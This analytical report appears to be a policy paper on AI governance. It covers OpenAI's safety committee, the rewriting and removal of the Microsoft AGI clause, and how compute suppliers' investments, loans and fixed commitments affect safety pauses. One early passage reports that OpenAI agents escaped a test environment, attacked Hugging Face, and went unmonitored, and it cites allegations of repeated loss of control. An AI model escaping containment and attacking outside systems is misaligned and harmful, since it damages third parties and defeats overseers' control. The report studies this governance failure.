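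This is the best evidence that the committee has some effect. But it is one member's account, and it leaves out the names of the models, the length of the delays and the reasons for them. The two requests may have come before the restructuring, in which case they would not show whether the 2025 conditions had any effect. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

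In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the cyber tests three days later. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system it uses to monitor models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

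The committee had authority over development as well as releases, so it could have demanded better containment. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing the review of the attack, but the damage had already happened by then. The power to stop releases does not help much if the danger appears during testing and the committee meets only part-time.

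After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back larger training runs for longer, and delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes these decisions as the company's own and does not mention the committee. In late September, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee may have pressed for that decision, or managers may have made it themselves, whether or not they expected the committee to object.

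OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a staff advisory group "may" review the company's safety determinations and that the committee may oversee them. This is vaguer than an approval right. OpenAI could clarify it by publishing the contract between the foundation and the company, or by listing each delay that the committee requested.

The policy that the committee oversees, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, was also out of date. It sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards. The framework dated from April 2025, and by September 2026 it still did not reflect the committee's new position or its power to halt releases. It also specified no safeguards for a model at the "critical" level, which Astra had just reached for hacking. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the document. Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI some credit for this but objected that the safeguards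 should have come before the incident.

The information duties have worked less well, if Bonta's account is right. The memorandum promised him regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations, but in September 2026 he opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and later subpoenaed the company. On 16 November he sued the foundation and the company under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied that it had published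 a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem found at every major AI laboratory.

### New money and a planned listing

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The new shares reduced the foundation's percentage stake but not its right to appoint directors. The round also made the foundation much richer on paper, and by September its stake was worth close to $200 billion. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose almost $10 billion that it could have given away. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable stake. The foundation's directors must ignore such a loss when they decide a safety question, but they are also responsible for a charity whose budget depends on the share price.

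OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had not decided when to list. By October it was planning to list in 2027, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*.

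A listing would not by itself end the foundation's control. If OpenAI wanted to let public shareholders help elect directors, the foundation would have to approve the change in writing and give Bonta 21 days' notice first. But the memorandum does not require the foundation to refuse, and investment banks may argue that shares with more votes would sell for more. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's approval right will survive the listing.

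A listing would also change what happens if the board dismisses a chief executive again. In 2023 the staff were waiting for a single share sale, which the dismissal put at risk. Employees of a listed company can usually sell whenever trading rules allow, so those who had already sold would have less reason to revolt. Shares still held by employees and the foundation would lose value within minutes of the announcement.

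OpenAI's draft registration statement was still confidential in November 2026. The company has to publish the statement at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, and the exhibits will include its charter. They may also include the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, if OpenAI and its lawyers consider it material.

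## Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause (2019 to April 2026)

OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft used this to bargain over the AGI clause in their contracts. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies rewrote the clause in 2023 and 2025 and dropped it in April 2026. OpenAI never declared that it had built AGI, so the clause never took effect.

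| Version | Who decides that AGI exists | Definition | What changes for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI can cut off its access |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, by a method that Microsoft approves | Reportedly adds the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Loses exclusive rights; accounts differ on access |
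| October 2025 | OpenAI, then a panel of experts | Not published | Loses exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and access to research methods, but keeps the models |
| 27 February 2026 | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 |
| 27 April 2026 | Nobody | None | Licence and payments no longer depend on AGI |

### The board's judgement in 2019

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it received a commercial licence and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. If OpenAI's board determined that the company had achieved AGI, OpenAI could end Microsoft's access, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which relayed reporting by The Information. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026)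 follows this clause through OpenAI's public statements, starting with its 2019 plan to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies".

The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page document defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's Charter uses almost the same words. But when OpenAI announced the partnership, it described AGI as a system that could match world experts and master more fields than any one person. Software that did most paid work slightly better than the average employee might meet the contract's definition but fall far short of the one in the announcement.

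The contract's definition would also have been hard to apply. Suppose computer work accounts for 45% of working hours but 55% of wages, and a system outperforms people at all of it but cannot do physical work. The system would outperform humans at most economically valuable work if value is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours. A judge would have had to choose a measure or defer to the board.

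The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The clause would cost Microsoft nothing unless OpenAI succeeded beyond almost anyone's expectations. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected most of the money from the deal to come from selling Azure cloud computing to OpenAI.

Microsoft also obtained an effective veto over major decisions at OpenAI, which proved more useful in 2025. GeekWire examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and found that major decisions, including changes to OpenAI's structure, mergers and payments to partners, needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

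### The profit test of 2023

When Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023, the companies added a definition of "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits due to investors, even if it had not yet done so. Microsoft had to approve the method for making this determination, according to The Decoder.

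A court would have found this test little easier to apply than the original one because, although it named a sum of money, it depended on a forecast of sales, costs and competition. The choice of method could decide the result. A system that could earn $10 billion a year would pass a $100 billion test over ten years but fail it over five. Microsoft's approval of the method therefore gave the company some protection against an early declaration.

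It is also unclear how much profit the test required. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* gave a figure of around $100 billion or more for OpenAI's early investors, at a time when the company did not expect an annual profit until 2029. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified at the 2026 trial that OpenAI would need $275 billion to pay everyone in full. Microsoft's own maximum was $92 billion and was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, so after four increases it would have been about $191 billion before adjusting for inflation. If the test followed these amounts, OpenAI would have needed a more profitable system each year to pass it.

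Accounts also differ on what Microsoft would lose after an AGI declaration. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) described very broad rights before AGI and limited access afterwards. GeekWire wrote that a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. But Musk's lawyer said at the trial that the 2023 agreement had expanded Microsoft's access to include AGI, and a source had earlier told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. These accounts would be consistent if only Sufficient AGI, rather than ordinary AGI, affected Microsoft's access after 2023, but none of them confirms this.

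### Early or late

Microsoft wanted any declaration of AGI to come as late as possible. It was building OpenAI's models into its own products, and its contract reportedly barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030. An early declaration could have left it without OpenAI's best technology or the right to build a replacement. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had worried about this dependence in an April 2022 email, writing that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

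Declaring AGI early would have given OpenAI more independence from Microsoft, but for years OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computing power. In February 2021 Sam Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati testified that in 2022 he told staff OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to secure Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI's finance chief later wrote that the company still relied on a single supplier of computing in 2023.

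Suppose ending Microsoft's rights would be worth $30 billion to OpenAI, and there is a 30% chance that a court would uphold OpenAI's declaration of AGI. The declaration then has an expected value of $9 billion to OpenAI. If it would also lead Microsoft to withhold money and computing worth $20 billion, OpenAI would be foolish to make it, and Microsoft can ignore the threat. Once other suppliers can replace most of what Microsoft provides, OpenAI's loss might fall to $5 billion, and Microsoft has to take the threat seriously even though it would probably win in court.

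By mid-2025 OpenAI was renting servers from Oracle and Google. Microsoft was building its own models so that it would depend less on OpenAI, but it had trouble reproducing OpenAI's methods. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not sharing what the contract required. OpenAI was coming to need Microsoft less while Microsoft still needed OpenAI, so declaring AGI would have hurt Microsoft more and OpenAI less.

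### The bargaining of 2025

Altman suggested in 2025 that AGI was within sight. Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and proposed a much higher bar: the world economy growing 10% a year. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Both men's predictions matched their companies' interests and are therefore weak evidence of how close AGI was.

Microsoft wanted OpenAI to remove the clause and extend Microsoft's access beyond 2030. OpenAI wanted Microsoft to approve the restructuring, accept less than its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, and give up its rights to future profits in exchange for roughly a third of the restructured company. One compromise under discussion would have replaced AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a higher threshold that OpenAI would presumably reach later.

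OpenAI reportedly considered accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour, while Microsoft threatened to let the talks stall, which would have preserved its existing rights. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" but that the conversion fell within its right of approval. He also said that Microsoft had never rejected a request, according to GeekWire. Microsoft could still have put strong pressure on OpenAI by delaying, because OpenAI had to meet SoftBank's year-end deadline.

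Midway through the talks, an unnamed source told the Financial Times that OpenAI's AGI clause was "a negotiating chit", according to Tom's Hardware. The companies also disagreed about OpenAI's value. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, put it at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A lower valuation favoured Microsoft because its capped claim on profits would then convert into a larger stake in the company. On 11 September the companies signed a memorandum that gave Microsoft 32.5%, which later share sales reduced to 27%, and allowed 45 days to agree on the remaining terms.

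### The expert panel

The final agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, still let OpenAI declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. It also reduced what depended on the result:

- Microsoft would have the models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- It would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
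- It would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure would remain the only cloud offering the models through an API (the connection that lets other software use a model), until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it could make the payments over a longer period.

Microsoft could now develop AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply. These limits were far above what developers were then using to train leading models. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI could also sell products other than APIs on any cloud.

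An early declaration could no longer take the models away from Microsoft, but its timing still affected how much money Microsoft received. OpenAI's revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025. If Microsoft received 20% of all of it, each year before the panel verified AGI was worth about $4 billion to Microsoft, and more as OpenAI grew. OpenAI therefore still had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a financial reason to hope the panel would disagree.

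Only OpenAI could start the process. The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but the published terms included no way to challenge OpenAI for declaring AGI too late or not at all. This suited the two companies' dispute over money, but it would be a serious gap in a safety term, because a developer that wants to avoid restrictions has an incentive to understate what its system can do.

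The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI. The Decoder also reported that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. Nothing published explained how the companies would choose the experts, and a panel that Microsoft had helped to select could have taken a very different view from one that OpenAI selected alone.

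### The dispute over Amazon

Six days after the October agreement took effect, OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon. In February 2026 it agreed to a much larger partnership, in which Amazon would invest up to $50 billion. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 February that Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. The two companies would also build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" on Amazon's cloud.

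Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement the same day, saying that the new deals changed nothing between them. Microsoft wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained "the same", but published neither. The companies also said that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs, which treat each request separately and keep no memory of earlier ones. Any stateless requests resulting from OpenAI's work with Amazon would run on Azure, and so would Frontier.

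A stateful system remembers earlier steps in a task, so OpenAI could argue that the product with Amazon fell outside Azure's exclusive rights. But such a system still has to send a model one request after another, and Microsoft could argue that those rights covered each request. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50B Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. According to Techzine, Microsoft held that all access to OpenAI's models had to go through Azure. TechSpot quoted an unnamed person at Microsoft as saying, "we'll sue them if they breach it".

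A judge could have decided this dispute by reading the contract and asking engineers where each request went. But Microsoft had good reasons to avoid a lawsuit. It owned about a quarter of OpenAI, so for every dollar it won in damages, its stake would have lost roughly 25 cents in value. OpenAI also accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, according to figures in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). Microsoft did not sue, and Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated new terms personally over several weeks.

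### The terms of 27 April 2026

OpenAI (2026) published the following terms:

- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud.
- Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and products come out first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities".
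- OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.
- Microsoft remains a major shareholder.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gave the share of revenue OpenAI pays Microsoft as 20% and noted that the companies did not specify the cap on total payments. If the cap were $40 billion, for example, OpenAI would stop paying once it had earned $200 billion in revenue subject to the share. Microsoft had also been paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

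The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison, Foley and Ars Technica all concluded from its wording about technology progress that the clause was gone, and GeekWire also reported that the companies had removed it. They are probably right, since the revenue payments, the licence and the choice of cloud no longer depend on AGI. A small doubt remains because the announcement covers models and products but not research methods, and the companies did not say whether Microsoft's access to those methods still ends when the panel verifies AGI.

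The most visible benefit was OpenAI's freedom to sell its models through Amazon, which quickly began offering them. Microsoft no longer had to make payments to OpenAI or fear that an AGI declaration would end the payments it received. David Berry, an analyst at Foley's firm, said that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic, which he thought was arguably the industry leader by then. Microsoft needed exclusive rights to one developer's models less than it had in 2023.

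### Safety term or bargaining leverage?

The Decoder described the clause's original purpose as keeping a potentially world-changing technology from belonging solely to one profit-driven company. The 2019 contract fits this description well. Although OpenAI needed Microsoft's money, it reserved its most powerful future technology for an organisation controlled by a nonprofit, and let the nonprofit's board decide whether AGI had been reached. A company that cared only about its next investment would have had little reason to insist on these terms.

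The clause protected OpenAI's mission only by denying Microsoft technology after a declaration of AGI. A declaration would not have required OpenAI to test a dangerous model, delay it or let an outsider examine it, and OpenAI could have kept selling the model itself. The clause therefore made sense as a safety term only if OpenAI would handle AGI more responsibly than Microsoft. That was easier to believe in 2019, when OpenAI had a cap on profits and a board that controlled the business, than after 2023, when the staff and Microsoft forced the board to take Altman back.

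The profit test had even less to do with safety, because profit is a poor measure of danger. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, might never earn much. The test mainly protected investors by letting Microsoft keep its exclusive rights until OpenAI could plausibly pay Microsoft everything it was owed.

The 2025 bargaining suggests that the clause had become leverage. OpenAI gave up its power to keep AGI from Microsoft in a deal that gained it approval for its restructuring and more commercial freedom. After that deal, the clause affected mostly money and exclusivity, so the April 2026 amendment removed little that still protected the mission. If the companies had seen the clause mainly as a safeguard, they would probably have replaced it with another. In October 2025 they published the phrase "appropriate safety guardrails" without defining it, and in April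 they announced no safety term.

The clause most likely began as a sincere precaution and became leverage when AGI started to look possible and OpenAI needed something from Microsoft. OpenAI could still have served its mission by using that leverage to obtain safety commitments. Neither company announced any in 2025 beyond that phrase, and the stronger conditions on the restructuring came from the attorneys general.

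An unverifiable trigger can have value as a threat. Microsoft bargained hard to remove the AGI clause because it could not predict when OpenAI's board would act or how a court would respond. The same uncertainty made the clause hard to plan around, and by April 2026 the companies had replaced it with the years 2030 and 2032 and a sum of money, all of which a court can verify. This fits the economists' argument that parties should tie rights to events they can prove.

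The AGI clause's removal is weaker evidence that unverifiable triggers cannot last. The panel introduced in October 2025 had already solved part of the problem, because a judge would have had to decide only whether the panel had verified AGI, not what AGI was. The companies dropped that version after six months without referring a case to the panel. In the same amendment they gave up Azure's exclusivity, although a court could have enforced it. Both terms had become inconvenient, and no one outside the two companies could make them keep either one.

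No court ever ruled on a declaration of AGI, so the clause's history doesn't show whether a judge would have respected the board's decision. It also provides little evidence about narrower triggers, such as a model's ability to break into a specified set of computer systems without help. An outside tester can check for that ability within weeks, and a contract could suspend Microsoft's access to a model that has it until certain safeguards were in place.

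## Compute suppliers as investors and creditors (2023 to 2026)

Microsoft owned a large share of OpenAI, supplied its computing power and sold competing products. Amazon and Google are in the same position at Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic money to rent its chips. A supplier that is also a lender can withhold machines or the next investment, and may also be able to demand early repayment.

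### What regulators found in the private contracts

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They blacked out many details and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a term, so readers usually cannot tell which companies agreed to it.

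At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Neither right is a veto, but a supplier that learns of a planned delay before it is final can argue against it, and the developer knows that the same supplier will decide whether to invest again.

At least one developer also had to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those it sold itself, so it could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. The rule was probably meant to protect the cloud company's sales, but it would make it harder for a developer to launch cautiously, with a small release through its own service, where it can watch how people use the model and withdraw it quickly.

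The cloud companies also learned a lot about developers they competed with. One received weekly revenue figures and updates on customers. Another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and at least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. An outside evaluator with this much information would normally have to promise not to compete.

Under the contracts, the cloud company invests in the developer, which promises to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. The FTC's staff called this "circular spending". If a supplier invests $4 billion and gets $3 billion back in cloud orders that cost it $1.5 billion to fill, its net spending is $2.5 billion, which is the most it can lose if the developer fails.

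| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

These figures date from before January 2025. By late 2026 Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon's cloud was more than eight times what Amazon had invested, so Anthropic now has to fund most of this spending with money from customers and other investors rather than from Amazon.

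The FTC's report was not a legal analysis and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. According to Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), it was still uncertain in August 2025 how much the report would matter under the Trump administration.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether Microsoft had gained a higher level of control over OpenAI. British merger law recognises three levels, from lowest to highest: material influence, which is the ability to influence a company's commercial policy, according to the law firm Weil; control in practice; and legal control. The CMA can review a deal only if the deal gives a company one of these levels for the first time or raises its existing level.

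The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had not gone from material influence over OpenAI to control in practice, so the CMA could not review the partnership as a merger. The CMA still found that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, as the law firm Macfarlanes points out. Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* lists Microsoft's supply of computing among the sources of influence the CMA considered, and quotes the CMA's warning that the decision did not rule out competition concerns.

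In a separate case, the CMA accepted that Microsoft did not have material influence over the French developer Mistral. Weil found the decision useful mainly for setting out how the CMA would judge whether contracts, rather than shares, give a company influence over an AI developer. Material influence matters for safety because delaying a model is also a commercial policy decision, so a supplier with such influence may be able to affect it without a vote.

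### Money that depends on milestones

The exhibits that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 include five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Rijo reported that the Google agreement lets Google make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. The targets are secret, so the following example uses assumed figures.

Suppose Google has agreed to invest $10 billion in a developer once the developer's annual revenue reaches $60 billion. The developer expects $63 billion, but delaying a new model would cost it $5 billion in sales. It would then miss the target by $2 billion, and Google would not have to invest. The developer would lose less than $10 billion, because it would keep the shares it would have given Google. If other investors would pay 5% less per share, raising the same sum from them would cost it about $500 million in extra shares. But if nobody else would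 invest, the developer might have to release the model without delay or run out of money.

Anthropic was in a much better position after its listing, so losing one of Google's payments would be unlikely to force a release. Milestones put more pressure on a developer when its business is doing badly, which is also when it is most likely to miss them.

Amazon's tranches depend on computing capacity, not revenue, so delaying a finished model would not necessarily affect them. Stopping work on larger models might affect them if the developer then no longer wanted the capacity that the tranches depend on.

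Rijo also reported that Amazon caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%. Press estimates put Amazon's holding after the listing at 14.7%, so the cap cannot simply limit all the shares Amazon owns. The percentage may be calculated from a different total, such as one that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue, or the cap may apply only to certain purchases. In general, a cap of this kind limits how much of a supplier's investment can become shares. If a supplier owns 11% and could convert a loan into another 3%, a 12% cap would let it convert only a third of the loan for now. The supplier might remain a lender for the rest and still have an interest in being repaid on time.

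Amazon is now also investing in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, under a February 2026 deal worth up to $50 billion. The distribution rights Amazon received resemble the exclusivity rights in the FTC's report more than they resemble Anthropic's tranches, because they give Amazon something to sell rather than setting a target for OpenAI to meet.

Owning part of both Anthropic and OpenAI could make Amazon slightly more tolerant of a pause at one of them. Suppose a pause reduces Anthropic's value by $20 billion and OpenAI gains $10 billion in value from customers who switch. With 14.7% of Anthropic, Amazon loses about $2.9 billion. If it also owned 5.9% of OpenAI, roughly what $50 billion would buy at OpenAI's March valuation, it would recover about $600 million. Owning part of both also carries a risk, because a supplier that sees confidential information from two rivals could pass it from one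 to the other.

### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom works with Google on chips called tensor processing units (TPUs). Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to leasing TPU capacity for five years, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Anthropic (2026) said in April it expected the capacity from its latest agreement with Google and Broadcom to start arriving in 2027.

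Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of rent. Anthropic receives no cash for the notes, so it cannot use them to hire staff or pay another supplier. It told investors it did not expect to sell any notes before its listing.

The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash. Over an assumed five-year term, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. Broadcom could also convert notes into Anthropic shares. Anthropic redacted several of the conversion prices in its financing agreements, so outsiders cannot fully work out how much of the company its suppliers might come to own.

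Reuters reported that some defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due immediately and limit its use of the notes to cover them. This is a greater danger to Anthropic than the higher rate. With four years of the lease left, Anthropic would owe about $100 billion if the rent is spread evenly. If half of that fell due at once, it would need $50 billion just as its credit from Broadcom was limited. A safety pause would probably not cause such a default as long as Anthropic kept paying rent, but a pause that left it short of cash could.

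Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. It warned investors that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing. For example, Anthropic could end up in a dispute over chip prices with one of its own creditors.

Outside lenders finance some of the chips Broadcom supplies to Anthropic. On 26 October 2026, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a new company that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom supports the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the safest layer of debt. In a similar $35 billion deal in June, according to Forkast, Broadcom promised to cover about $30 billion of notes if Anthropic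 stopped paying rent or the chips sold for too little.

Lenders often watch a borrower closely, but lenders with this protection have less reason to because they are relying on Broadcom as well as Anthropic. Those considering the $4.6 billion of notes without the protection had more reason to ask questions. Some told Semafor that they had not received a detailed look at Anthropic's finances, and some decided not to lend. Anthropic's public filing has since provided much of that information, but lenders mainly need to know whether the company can pay, and finding that out tells them little about whether its models are safe.

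### What a six-month pause costs

Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft are due "regardless of actual usage", according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi. Such a promise affects safety decisions because the developer owes the money even if it doesn't use the compute. If a developer had a lease the size of Anthropic's TPU lease, $125.2 billion over five years, and the rent were spread evenly, it would owe $12.5 billion for six months.

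The other figures are assumptions. The developer uses 40% of its capacity to train new models and 60% to serve customers. Its next model would earn $1.5 billion a month after other costs. The developer finds a safety problem, stops training and holds back the new model for six months, but keeps selling its existing models.

| | Pays only for capacity it uses | Pays regardless of use |
|---|---|---|
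| Earnings lost from the new model | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Rent saved on idle capacity | $5 billion | nothing |
| Net cost of the pause | $4 billion | $9 billion |

The fixed commitment more than doubles the cost of the pause because it removes the developer's chance to save $5 billion. The full $12.5 billion in rent is not part of that cost, because the developer owes it whether or not it pauses.

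The developer can reduce this loss by finding other work for the idle chips, such as safety research or serving existing customers. If that work is worth $2 billion, the pause costs $7 billion. Anthropic could easily have found such work in early 2026. It had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). It had to limit how much customers could use. The same commitment would cost a developer much more if demand fell short of its forecast.

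A fixed commitment makes a pause more expensive for the developer but gives the supplier less reason to oppose one. If the developer pays only for the compute it uses, a pause costs the supplier $5 billion in revenue, so the supplier has a strong reason to object. If the developer pays whether or not it uses the compute, the supplier receives the same rent and loses only through any shares it owns in the developer.

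Anthropic could afford a pause of this size. It had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before its listing. But it also had around $450 billion in cloud commitments due over the next seven to ten years, most of which it could not cancel. A longer pause, or one at a developer with less cash, could lead to missed payments and the early demands for rent described above.

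### SpaceX's right to withdraw

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are more flexible. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI laboratory xAI, agreed to supply Anthropic with the entire capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's own laboratory continued to use Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, the price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both sites.

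The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that either company can end those agreements with 90 days' notice. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* calculates that, with an initial period of three months, this amounts to a minimum commitment of six months. If a six-month pause began after the initial period, Anthropic could give notice on the first day. It would pay $3.75 billion for the next 90 days and save the same amount over the remaining three months, although it might not get the capacity back.

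SpaceX can also leave on 90 days' notice, without giving a safety reason. Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term because it might need the chips itself. He also claimed in a post on X that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that this was not in the formal press release, and no published contract wording confirms it.

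The claimed right would matter only if it let SpaceX act in less than 90 days. It would also be hard to enforce, because a judge would have to decide what counts as harming humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed Musk himself would decide and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", and his company trains a competing model, so Anthropic would have good reason to suspect his motives.

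SpaceX would lose a large share of its revenue if it withdrew. Anthropic provided about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg figures relayed by IBTimes UK. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX earned more than half its money by renting computing to Anthropic and Google, while Musk was sidelining internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. The two companies had by then signed agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), although some conditions allow reductions or cancellation.

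Musk could change his position if he needed the chips for his own models more than SpaceX needed the rent. SpaceX is therefore more likely to withdraw because chips are scarce than because Anthropic's models have become dangerous.

### Should suppliers police safety?

No published supplier contract contains a confirmed safety term that a court could readily enforce. The FTC's staff grouped the key terms they found under equity and revenue, influence and exclusivity, spending, shared resources, and new products. None of these categories is about safety, but the staff were studying competition and may have left out unrelated terms. The agreements Rijo described deal with rent, interest and milestones. His list of Anthropic's exhibits does not include its cloud purchase contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are more likely to contain a right to suspend service. Cloud companies'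 standard terms usually let them suspend customers for illegal activity or attacks on other computers, but these rules do not require anyone to test a model before release.

Suppliers are well placed to enforce a safety rule because they control the machines and can often see how much computing a customer uses. A developer cannot quickly replace hundreds of thousands of chips, and a supplier can stop a training run within hours instead of the months a lawsuit takes. Musk's post can be read as an argument for this role, since he promised computing to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity".

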